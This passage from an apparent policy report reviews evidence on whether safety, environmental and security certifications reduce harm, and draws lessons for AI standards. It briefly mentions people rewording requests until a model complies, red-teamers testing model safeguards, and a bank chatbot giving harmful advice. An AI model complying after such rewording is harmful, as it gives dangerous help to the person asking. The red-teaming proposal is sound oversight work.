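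Martin Cottam, who chaired ISO's committee on workplace safety, described an earlier version of the study in LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a certification company. That version used just over 1,300 certifications supplied by ten certifiers. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to adopt the standard. Each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds of adoption within two years, and each additional case that caused lost working time with 36% lower odds.

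Viswanathan and colleagues combined matching with difference-in-differences and estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. According to Cottam, the earlier version also found some reduction in the most severe cases, but the estimate was imprecise.

This is probably the best evidence that a management-system certificate can reduce physical harm. It covers far fewer workplaces than the 1,300 that were certified, because the Bureau surveys only a sample each year. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* gives the number of certified workplaces studied as roughly 300. BSI, which sells certification, also claims that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit, which is too strong for an observational study in one country.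 Employers also record the injuries themselves. A new safety system might lead staff to record more of them, which would hide an improvement, or it might give managers a target and discourage reporting.

Danish researchers found no such benefit. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, from 2010 to 2018. Adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and a 15% lower risk three years after it. They also showed no relative improvement in reportable accidents overall.

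Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell whether workplaces that were already safer chose to certify or whether adopters improved while preparing for the audit. In the second case, part of the 14% is a benefit of certification that came before the audit.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem. If we treat the Danish estimates from before and after certification as independent, their margins of error allow for anything from an 18% fall to an 18% rise in relative risk. A 20% fall is only just outside that range. Danish employers also had a legal duty to assess workplace risks, so the standard may have added less there.

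*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that those with certified systems rated themselves higher on both systematic processes and the content of their safety work. The higher scores may partly reflect better documentation, because managers who have just documented their procedures for an auditor will find it easy to list them in a survey. The accident records show no matching improvement after certification.

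Larger samples don't solve the selection problem. Inail and Accredia's *The Effectiveness of Accredited Certifications for Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2024) compares about 26,000 certified Italian companies with a corresponding set of uncertified ones. Accidents were between 14% and 41% less frequent at the certified companies, depending on the industry. Accredia's president treats this in his foreword as evidence that certification reduces risk. But some of the gap could have existed before certification, as it did in Denmark, and Accredia has an interest in the answer because it accredits Italy's certifiers. We also can't assume that safer firms always apply first, since Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms that sought certificates had worse accident rates.

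The type of company may also matter. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability were all better than the researchers would have expected without certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault at one stage quickly disrupted the next. A formal system may be more useful there because no single supervisor can see the whole process. But the breadth of the gains also calls for caution, because a company undergoing a general overhaul might improve on all four measures and get certified along the way.

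### Quality management and employees

ISO 9001 is about meeting customers' requirements, so any effect on workers' safety is a by-product. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were far more likely to survive. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

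The injury result is small, but it offers some reassurance that paperwork does not make work more dangerous, since injuries did not rise. The survival result is harder to interpret because a company that expects to close next year has little reason to pay for a certificate, and matching companies on past size and growth can't fully account for what their managers expect.

### Environmental management and compliance with the law

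ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is the environmental equivalent. A certified site has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, asked whether certification makes American facilities more likely to obey air pollution law. Of the 3,709 facilities in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance.

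Their theory treats certification as membership of a club. A factory could adopt the same practices on its own, but outsiders would find the change hard to notice. The certificate gives it a reputation that non-members don't get, which repays the initial cost of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. Nine state and federal regulators told them that ISO 14001 showed some commitment, although one said very few would "give ISO 14001 certified facilities an auto pass".

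Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they rounded down to 7%, or about 25 days a year. The raw difference was only about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%.

Under the formula, a 7.7-point reduction from certification is consistent with a gap of only 1.1 points if the selection effect was about 6.6 points in the other direction. Without certificates, the certified facilities would then have been out of compliance about 19% of the time. This is plausible, because facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. The split is rough, since the reported whole-sample average of 11.4% does not fit the two group averages. But it implies that most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical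 correction for selection.

That correction has weak points. Potoski and Prakash used each facility's earlier emissions as an instrument, assuming that these affect compliance only by influencing whether the facility joins. They argue that US air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting, not how much a plant may emit. But a plant that emits more may have more equipment that can be out of compliance. The result holds without this instrument, but the correction then depends on an assumption about the shape of a statistical distribution. The outcome also covers all of 2000 and 2001, so it may include months before a facility was certified.

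In a companion paper, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* contrasts their findings, and similar ones by Arimura, Hibiki and Katayama, with more sceptical work by Dahlström and colleagues. Their 2003 study of British industrial sites found that sites with formal management systems had better environmental procedures but no fewer incidents or breaches.

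Boiral and colleagues (2018), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 papers published between 1996 and 2015 and found mostly positive results for the standard. But they warned that researchers had asked similar questions with similar methods, which tended to produce predictable and optimistic answers. Because the papers share this weakness, together they are much less persuasive than one would expect from 94 studies.

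### Responsible Care without outside audits

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, in response to chemical accidents and pollution. Members had to adopt its codes of practice but, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, did not need independent certification until 2005. For years, a company could therefore join with little risk that an outsider would check whether it followed the codes.

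King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving other members to make the improvements.

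Selection could explain this too, if dirtier companies joined because they most needed the reputation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for selection using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their instruments was based on the characteristics of a company's other plants, which may influence whether the company joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They still found no reduction in pollution from membership, and several estimates showed an increase.

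However, in a separate paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same economists found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents over the same years. This suggests the programme was more than public relations. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Managers may have applied the codes where doing so served the company's interests.

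### When the law requires a plan

Governments sometimes require firms to manage a risk without specifying the method or the result, an approach known as management-based regulation. Under the accident provisions of the US Clean Air Act, for example, firms must list their hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios for catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a prevention plan (Coglianese and Nash 2006). California's SB 53 takes much the same approach, requiring AI developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks.

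Such laws help researchers because firms don't choose whether to take part. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied 14 US states that had adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared those covered by the rules with plants elsewhere. The covered plants reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more and were more likely to change their production to generate less waste. The benefit lasted about six years.

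So a requirement to plan can change what firms do even when they can choose a weak plan. Bennear attributes this to firms discovering cheap improvements they had never looked for. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can discover each improvement only once. Selection could still account for some of the effect, because states that pass such laws may differ from those that don't. Plants also report their own releases.

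Coglianese and Nash later reviewed the evidence on systems that firms use to track and meet their legal duties, in *Compliance Management Systems: Do They Make a Difference?* (2021). They found fewer violations and better risk management in some cases, but the effects were modest. They also argued that such systems need committed managers and a supportive culture, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to the system itself.

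### Why the results differ

Outside audits are part of the explanation. Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that external auditors discouraged deliberate neglect, and the disappointing pollution results for Responsible Care come from years when the programme did not require outside audits. Andrew King, an early critic of the programme, reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry later introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping members that fell short. His newer research suggested that members had become more likely to have environmental systems that reduced toxic waste. But the industry changed the programme's leadership at about the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to audits alone. Audits are also neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, since Danish workplaces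 had them and did not improve further after certification, and chemical companies reduced accidents without them.

It also helps if the harm is easy to count. A factory manager can see last month's injuries, and a regulator can list the months in which a plant broke the rules. An AI developer has no comparable figure for how close its model came to helping someone build a weapon. Its management system could be failing for years without any visible sign. Much of the damage would also fall on outsiders, making it more like pollution than an explosion at the company's own plant.

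Regulatory pressure probably strengthens voluntary standards. In Potoski and Prakash's data, facilities that received more inspections, and those in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants, were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification. Potoski and Prakash found that certification improved compliance with laws already backed by inspectors and penalties. They explicitly do not claim that it would work as well if those laws were weaker. A certificate for managing AI risks that no law yet covers would lack that legal backing.

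Finally, the measured effect of certification depends on when researchers look. A study that begins on the date of the certificate will find little improvement if the company fixed its most obvious problems before the auditor arrived. If the benefits fade, as they did under the state planning laws, a study that stops after two years will overstate how long they last. Annual surveillance audits should slow that decline, but an auditor who checks that a company still follows its procedures may not notice that they no longer uncover new problems.

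## What the adoption of ISO 27001 shows

ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001. The two have the same structure, many companies certify against both, and the customers who ask for either certificate are mostly corporate. Some of the risks that both cover come from people who deliberately look for weaknesses, whereas a broken machine guard injures workers by accident. Hackers look for unpatched servers, and someone who wants help with a weapon may reword a request until a model complies.

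ISO/IEC 27001 differs from AI standards mainly in how much people already knew about the problem when it was written. It grew out of a British standard from the 1990s and appeared in 2005, by which time security staff had years of experience of how intruders get in and which defences stop them. AI developers are still working out which measures prevent which harms, so ISO/IEC 27001 should have been easier to make effective than an AI standard.

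### Who gets certified and why

ISO's annual survey counted 31,910 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide at the end of 2018, according to *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023). A year later it counted 36,362, compared with nearly 900,000 for the quality standard ISO 9001. The ISO/IEC 27001 total is probably much higher now. Japan alone had more than 7,700 certified organisations by the end of March 2024, according to the country's certification scheme (isms.jp).

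The best information on motives comes from a German survey, *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021), in which 125 certified companies rated reasons for adopting the standard from 1 to 5. Preventing incidents came first, at 4.09, followed by customer demand at 3.94. But among information and communication technology (ICT) companies, which make up most of the sample, customer demand came first, at 4.37. Companies in other sectors gave it only 3.29 and cared more about legal certainty. Hardly any companies had adopted the standard in response to a particular incident.

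The companies gave 4.35 to the statement that employees had become more aware of security and 4.03 to the statement that the risk of incidents had fallen. They gave only 2.56 to the statement that incidents now cost them less and 1.84 to the statement that their insurance premiums had dropped. The people answering were usually responsible for the security system they were rating, so the high scores are weak evidence. The low score for premiums is more interesting, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a client's security. If insurers thought the certificate meant many fewer claims, they would probably offer a discount that companies noticed.

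Only 54 of the 125 certificates covered the whole organisation. Another 61 covered the IT department, and ten had some other scope.

Many companies use the standard without getting certified. In Mirtsch's separate survey of German organisations, 53 had adopted ISO/IEC 27001, but only 20 of them held a certificate. Of the 150 that had adopted ISO 9001, 130 held one. Certified and uncertified adopters gave similar scores for improved security, but the certified ones reported clearly larger gains in reputation and sales. This suggests that the certificate itself is mostly useful for selling.

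Finnish companies vary in how much they publicize their ISO 27001 certification. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, searched the websites of 97 large ICT firms and found that 35 were certified. About half of those had published the certificate, and 20 mentioned it in their annual reports. Fifteen said little or nothing publicly about cybersecurity. A firm that doesn't advertise its certification may have wanted the internal discipline, or it may have sent the certificate directly to a customer who asked for it.

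### Share prices

Several researchers have tried to find out what certification is worth by looking at the stock market. Their method, the event study, compares a company's share price around the date of some news with what the price would probably have done otherwise. The researcher first uses about a year of earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then:

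abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The researcher adds up each company's abnormal returns over a few days and averages the totals across many companies.

*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) uses Capita, a British outsourcing company, as an example. One of Capita's subsidiaries renewed a security certificate on 6 December 2017. The market rose 0.195% that day. Capita's shares normally moved about half as much as the market, with a slight downward drift, so their expected rise was 0.039%. They rose 0.787%, an abnormal return of 0.748%. Abnormal returns over six days totalled 4.129%.

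One subsidiary's renewed certificate is very unlikely to have added 4% to Capita's value. Other news and chance also move share prices, so the method needs many companies. With enough of them, the unrelated movements should roughly cancel out.

Studies of share-price reactions to ISO/IEC 27001 certification have produced conflicting results. Deane and colleagues studied 111 announcements of certification by US companies between 2005 and 2015 and found an average abnormal return of +0.72% over the day of the announcement and the day before. Malliouris and Simpson studied up to 76 certifications, with Australia and Japan the most common countries, and found an average of −1.17% over six days. About 70% of the companies in their sample had negative returns. Two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, found no significant effect.

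Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers found their events. Deane and colleagues used announcements in news media such as Bloomberg and Reuters, and companies are more likely to announce a certificate that will please investors. Malliouris and Simpson took their dates from a public register, which also includes certificates that nobody publicised, but investors can't react to a certificate they haven't heard about.

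Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors expected the standard to cost more than it would save, but the size of the fall makes this difficult to accept. For a company worth €10 billion, 1.17% is €117 million. Most Portuguese companies in a 2018 survey had spent more than €50,000 on implementing the standard and getting certified. A multinational would spend far more, but probably nowhere near €117 million, and most of the certificates in Malliouris and Simpson's sample went to subsidiaries. They also consider that investors might have taken a certificate as a hint that the company had suffered a breach it hadn't disclosed. With so few companies, unrelated news seems at least as likely to explain the fall.

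Neither result measures security. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a certificate can raise profits by winning a contract even if the company leaves its defences unchanged. A certificate can also lower expected profits while making customers' data safer, because customers bear much of the harm from a breach. Malliouris and Simpson cite earlier research in which investors reacted well to security spending that a company could exploit commercially and badly to spending meant only to improve security.

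Studies of company accounts are more favourable. According to Özmen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Podrecca and colleagues of 143 companies listed in the United States linked certification to higher profitability and labour productivity, and to better sales, particularly at international firms. In a doctoral thesis on the standard, Podrecca concludes that investments in information security pay off financially. This fits what German companies said about reputation and sales. These findings do not show that certified companies lose less data, and companies that are already doing well can more easily afford certification.

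### Incidents at certified and uncertified organisations

Very few researchers have directly compared security incidents at certified and uncertified companies. The earliest comparison is from Japan, Eguchi and Yamada's *Comparative Study of Information Security Incidents Based on ISO 27001 Certification* (2013). Horikawa, Ohtani and colleagues (2016) report in *Proposal of Delta ISMS Model* that it showed certified companies had not necessarily reduced incidents compared with uncertified ones. This is evidence against a large and reliable benefit. But selection could be hiding a benefit, because companies that handle more sensitive data are more attractive to attackers and more likely to need a certificate.

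Horikawa and colleagues also looked through published comments from certified Japanese organisations. Nineteen comments mentioned accidents or incidents, and in eleven of them the organisation was evidently still having accidents. People with problems may be more likely to write comments, so these counts are weak evidence of how common accidents were.

Horikawa and colleagues' explanation is that the standard requires organisations to learn from incidents but gives no procedure for doing so. A department that loses a laptop will deal with the loss and correct the cause locally. At the annual review, top managers hear only whether the case is closed, which isn't enough to decide whether every other department should change its practice too. Horikawa and colleagues proposed a database that estimates the expected yearly loss from each type of accident and the cost of preventing it. They tried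 the procedure on past accident data from an organisation with about 800 employees but had not yet tested whether it reduces accidents.

Mirtsch's German survey asked whether an incident had ever affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information. The article states that organisations that had adopted the standard had fewer breaches. Its own table points the other way. Subtracting the adopters from the full sample gives this comparison:

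| Answer | Adopters of ISO/IEC 27001 | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 16 (30%) | 28 (22%) |
| Had no incident | 18 (34%) | 72 (57%) |
| Didn't know or didn't answer | 19 (36%) | 27 (21%) |
| Total | 53 | 127 |

Adopters had fewer incidents in total only because there were fewer adopters. Among respondents who answered yes or no, 47% of adopters had had an incident, compared with 28% of non-adopters. Özmen and colleagues have since repeated the mistake, reporting that Mirtsch found fewer breaches at certified organisations, although most of the adopters in the table had no certificate.

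The corrected figures don't show that the standard causes breaches either. Adopters were more often large companies, which attract more attacks. An organisation that monitors its networks will notice intrusions that others miss. The question also had no time limit, so some incidents may have happened before the organisation adopted the standard, and may even have prompted it to do so.

*A meta-analytical evaluation of ISO 27001's control domains* (Pandey, 2025), a Finnish bachelor's thesis, compared certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major data breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to preventing breaches. That is plausible, but a sample of breaches can't show whether certification lowers the chance of having one without data on how many similar organisations were certified overall.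 Suppose ten of the 40 breached organisations were certified. If a quarter of all similar organisations were certified, the certified ones were breached as often as the rest, but if half were certified, they were breached only a third as often.

One further study looked at technical security instead of incidents. Toftegaard (2022) examined certified electricity grid operators in Norway and found mixed results.

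No one appears to have estimated the causal effect of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on breaches, even though the standard is more than twenty years old. Companies prefer not to disclose incidents, and they don't always know about them.

A German rule may allow a better study. Starting in 2018, the regulator required certain energy companies to show an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Because these companies did not choose to be certified, a researcher could compare changes in their security with changes at similar companies the rule didn't cover. The researcher would still need a measure of security that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports, such as outside scans for unpatched systems.

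### Security controls in Israeli firms

There is better evidence on individual security measures. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli businesses using a mandatory official survey. The survey recorded which of 20 controls each firm used and whether it had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Of these firms, 46% had handled one.

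The study focuses on six basic controls that are relatively easy to put in place: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. Firms with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to have handled an attack than otherwise similar firms. The obvious explanation is that firms install controls after an attack or because they expect one, not that the controls are harmful.

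Gandal and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable. Israel's National Cyber Directorate had published guidance on cyber defence in June 2017, and the survey asked firms whether they had implemented it. The 384 firms that said they had fully implemented it were more likely to have had the controls in place before the 12 months the survey covered. The method uses only the differences in controls and attacks that are associated with implementing the guidance.

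With this correction, having all six controls reduced the probability of an incident by 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which were large, had high revenues and used e-commerce and cloud services, the predicted probability fell from 80% to 42%.

The arithmetic shows how much depends on the instrument. After adjustment for size, industry and similar factors, firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls. The estimate implies that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. The method credits the whole of that second difference to the additional controls:

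5.8 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 38 percentage points

This is correct only if implementing the guidance affects incidents solely through the controls. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance affects incidents through precautions. But a vigilant firm may also have staff who report suspicious emails quickly and managers who don't put off repairs. If such habits explained half of the 5.8 points, the estimated effect of the controls would fall by half, to 19 points.

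Gandal and colleagues point out a possible bias in the other direction. Some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. The estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5.

Finally, an "incident" in this survey includes attempted attacks that the security team had to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an attack said it had harmed them. The study is still the nearest thing to causal evidence, and it suggests that basic controls more likely than not bring a substantial benefit. It does not test certification, since a firm could have all six controls without a certificate, or vice versa.

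### Certifying the controls themselves

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate is much closer to what Gandal and colleagues studied. The government launched it in 2014 for companies bidding for contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. It covers five technical areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. Companies have to renew it every year. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside body checks that the controls are in place.

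ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess its risks, choose its controls and explain its choices, while Cyber Essentials prescribes most of the controls. For example, Cyber Essentials requires companies to install important security updates within 14 days, and a company can't choose a longer deadline. An assessor can then check whether a computer has the update.

The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims are a better measure than managers' opinions because they reflect actual losses. But the figure is a raw comparison, so some of the gap may come from other differences between organisations with the controls and those without them. Even if those differences explained most of the gap, the remaining benefit could justify such a short list of measures.

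Investors seem to like Cyber Essentials certification, perhaps for commercial reasons rather than for its security. Malliouris and Simpson found an average abnormal return of 1.06% over six days for 145 certifications. A few large gains produced much of this, and the average fell to 0.30% when they limited the influence of extreme values. Many of the companies were in employment services or defence and depended on government contracts, so the certificate gave them access to revenue.

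A fixed list leaves out threats that its writers did not consider important, and it goes out of date. The Israeli survey's description of a strong password policy includes regular password resets and a required mix of letters, numbers and symbols. NIST has advised against both since 2017, because people respond by choosing predictable passwords. A company that followed an older checklist exactly would be doing what experts now discourage.

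In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues (2020) looked systematically for such problems in three American security standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. They asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that complied perfectly, and identified 148 issues of varying severity. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own workplaces and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, so a mistake could remain in force after someone had noticed it.

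ISO/IEC 27001 was not one of the three, and its flexibility should help it avoid some of these problems, since a certified company can drop a bad password rule, though it can also drop a good one. For well-understood threats such as unpatched software, a fixed requirement seems better. A management system is more useful for deciding what to do about risks that no list covers.

### The Equifax breach

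Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate when attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. They got in through a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit files. The site used Apache Struts, software whose developers had announced a serious flaw and released a fix in March. Equifax's security team told staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the dispute website, and a scan failed to reveal the omission. The attackers were inside from May until the end of July.

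Critics of certification often cite the case, but how much it counts against ISO/IEC 27001 depends on the certificate's scope. If the scope excluded the dispute website, the auditors had no reason to examine it, and the lesson is that customers should check what a certificate covers. If the scope included the website, the case counts more heavily against the standard, although one breach can't show whether certification reduces breaches overall.

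Equifax shows that a company can have a sensible procedure and still fail. It had a deadline for urgent fixes, a way of telling staff about them and a scan to check the result. An auditor who sampled other systems could have found all three working, but a simple test of the website itself would have revealed the missing fix.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence applies most directly to the theft of AI models. Stopping a rival or a foreign government from copying a model is an ordinary information-security problem, though a severe one. It requires up-to-date software, two-factor authentication and tight access control, so an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is probably more relevant here than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Basic controls won't stop the most capable governments, but a developer without them would be vulnerable to much weaker attackers.

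The Cyber Essentials approach applies less well to what the model itself might do, because researchers have not yet found a short list of measures that reliably prevents a model from helping to build a weapon. Standards bodies could still require something that an assessor can check directly. For example, they could require outside experts to spend 200 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards before release, and the developer to fix whatever they find. Such a rule would need frequent revision, since 200 hours could be plenty for one model and far too little for its successor.

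Companies will probably also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for commercial reasons. German technology companies got ISO 27001 certification largely because customers who were worried about their own data asked for it. Customers who ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification are likely to care more about leaked records or biased decisions than about harm to outsiders.

Better incident reporting would have helped to settle the argument over ISO/IEC 27001. AI regulators could start collecting incident reports now, together with each company's certificates and their scopes. For ordinary companies that use AI, these records might eventually support a proper comparison between certified and uncertified companies. They won't for frontier developers, because there are perhaps a dozen of them, most of the largest are already certified, and the worst accidents would be too rare to count. Evidence about these developers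 has to come from what each one did before and after it was certified.

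## How compliance turns into paperwork

Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one follows its procedures every day and the other looks at them only before an audit. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, not because they help with the work. A school with the expected plans and committees looks well run, which brings it money and support. If the plans get in the way of teaching, the school keeps them on paper and lets teachers carry on as before. Sociologists call this separation of formal structure from daily work *decoupling*.

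### Policies that staff ignore and policies that don't work

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two gaps. In a gap between policy and practice, staff don't follow the policy. In a gap between means and ends, staff follow the policy, but it doesn't serve its goal. Either can result in checkbox compliance, meeting the letter of a requirement without the change in practice it was meant to bring about.

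Suppose a bank has a chatbot that handles a million conversations a week, and about one in 10,000 contains seriously harmful financial advice. The bank requires staff to read 200 randomly chosen conversations each week. During a busy month they read none, then fill in the log as if they had read them. An auditor can discover this by comparing the log with computer records of which conversations staff opened.

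If staff do read all 200 conversations every week, they will read 10,400 a year and come across about one harmful one, while the chatbot produces roughly 100 harmful ones a week. The auditor sees 52 complete weekly logs and passes the file. A good auditor could ask whether 200 conversations are enough, but answering requires an estimate of how rare the harm is, and the bank may not have one.

Bromley and Powell argued that it has become more common for staff to follow policies that achieve nothing. Outsiders now demand more transparency, which makes policies harder to ignore. They also expect organisations to pursue more goals, including some, such as employee morale, where it is hard to tell whether a policy works. If this argument is right, stricter audits will mostly reduce the number of ignored policies, and useless ones will remain.

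### Why the paperwork survives

Compliance turns into paperwork partly because of how auditors work. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. This is sensible for a company's accounts. Nobody can recheck a million payments, so the auditor examines the procedure for approving them and tests a few. But the same approach spread to hospitals and universities, where good work is harder to define, and organisations responded by producing things that auditors could check. The bank might find more harmful advice if experienced staff searched for suspicious conversations, but their judgement would be harder to audit than whether they had reviewed 200 conversations.

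Courts and regulators may also accept structures that companies invented as evidence of compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes this happening in American discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about how an employer could show that it complied. Personnel managers and lawyers created written policies and complaint procedures. Once most large employers had these, judges began to see them as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about 1,000 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over the period.

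AI laws also leave room for compliance to become paperwork. California's SB 53, for example, refers to industry best practice, which is largely whatever developers already do. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that doesn't require employers to test hiring tools for bias but lets courts consider such tests in discrimination cases. Employers will have a reason to run good tests if judges examine them closely, but they might as well buy the cheapest if judges only ask whether a test took place.

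Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, thought companies would usually choose the cheaper option of a compliance programme that was only for show. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she pointed out that American law often treats companies more leniently if they have internal compliance programmes, although courts can't easily tell whether a programme works. She feared that companies would spend heavily on programmes that did little to prevent misconduct, and that the leniency would weaken deterrence. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since the best American study of workplace safety found fewer injuries after certification, though injuries are much easier to count than misconduct that a company is trying to hide.

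Policies adopted for show can also be put into practice over time. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a new policy largely for appearances. The agency recruited people who suited the policy, and as they gained influence, the agency began to carry it out. Similarly, a tester hired by an AI company to satisfy a customer's questionnaire might refuse to sign a weak assessment and point to the company's own written procedure.

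This answers the worry about ignored policies well, if the tester has the power to delay a release. It helps less with policies that don't work. A conscientious employee who holds the bank to its 200 conversations a week will still find only one harmful conversation a year.

### How well companies implement a standard

In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor studied when companies do more than the minimum. They surveyed firms in China that were all certified to the ISO 9000 quality standards and compared how thoroughly the firms had implemented them. How well a firm did so depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored the firm, and whether the firm expected them to punish it for falling short.

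A certificate seems to work best when customers keep checking suppliers themselves, although many ask for a certificate to avoid that effort. The survey can't fully separate cause from effect, because customers may watch suppliers more closely when they already value them. Still, the finding is discouraging for severe AI risks, because corporate customers have little ability or reason to monitor them.

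In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities that had implemented the environmental standard ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it badly. This may help explain why studies of ISO 14001's average effect disagree, since each average depends on how many poor implementers are in the sample. But good managers could be responsible for both the careful implementation and the better performance.

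A certificate can also give people a reason to stop checking. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev write in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* that Equifax subsidiaries relied on the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and failed to review security properly themselves.

Danylak and colleagues also ran an online experiment on what makes employees follow a certified company's rules. They asked 437 people to imagine working for a cloud provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Some read that breaking the rules was likely to cause a serious security breach, and others read that it was unlikely to. The researchers varied the risk of losing customers in the same way. Participants then read about a colleague who shared a password to save the company time and money, and rated how willing they would be to follow the rules in that situation.

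Participants who perceived a greater security threat were more afraid, and fear made them more willing to comply. Those who perceived a greater threat of losing customers were less willing. The researchers hadn't expected this and had no firm explanation. Participants were saying what they would do in an imaginary company, so the result may not carry over to real ones. If it does, pressure from customers may persuade managers to take a standard seriously, but the same argument may not work on their staff.

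### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the government's independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how that safety case was produced.

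The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had commissioned the safety case from BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. BAE's staff were supposed to identify the hazards in each part of the aircraft, assess how likely and serious each one was, and record how to control it. In 2004 BAE presented the job as finished, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and more than 30% unclassified.

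The safety case, which Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish", missed the danger from the duct. Parts of the design that created this danger had been in place for decades, and he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

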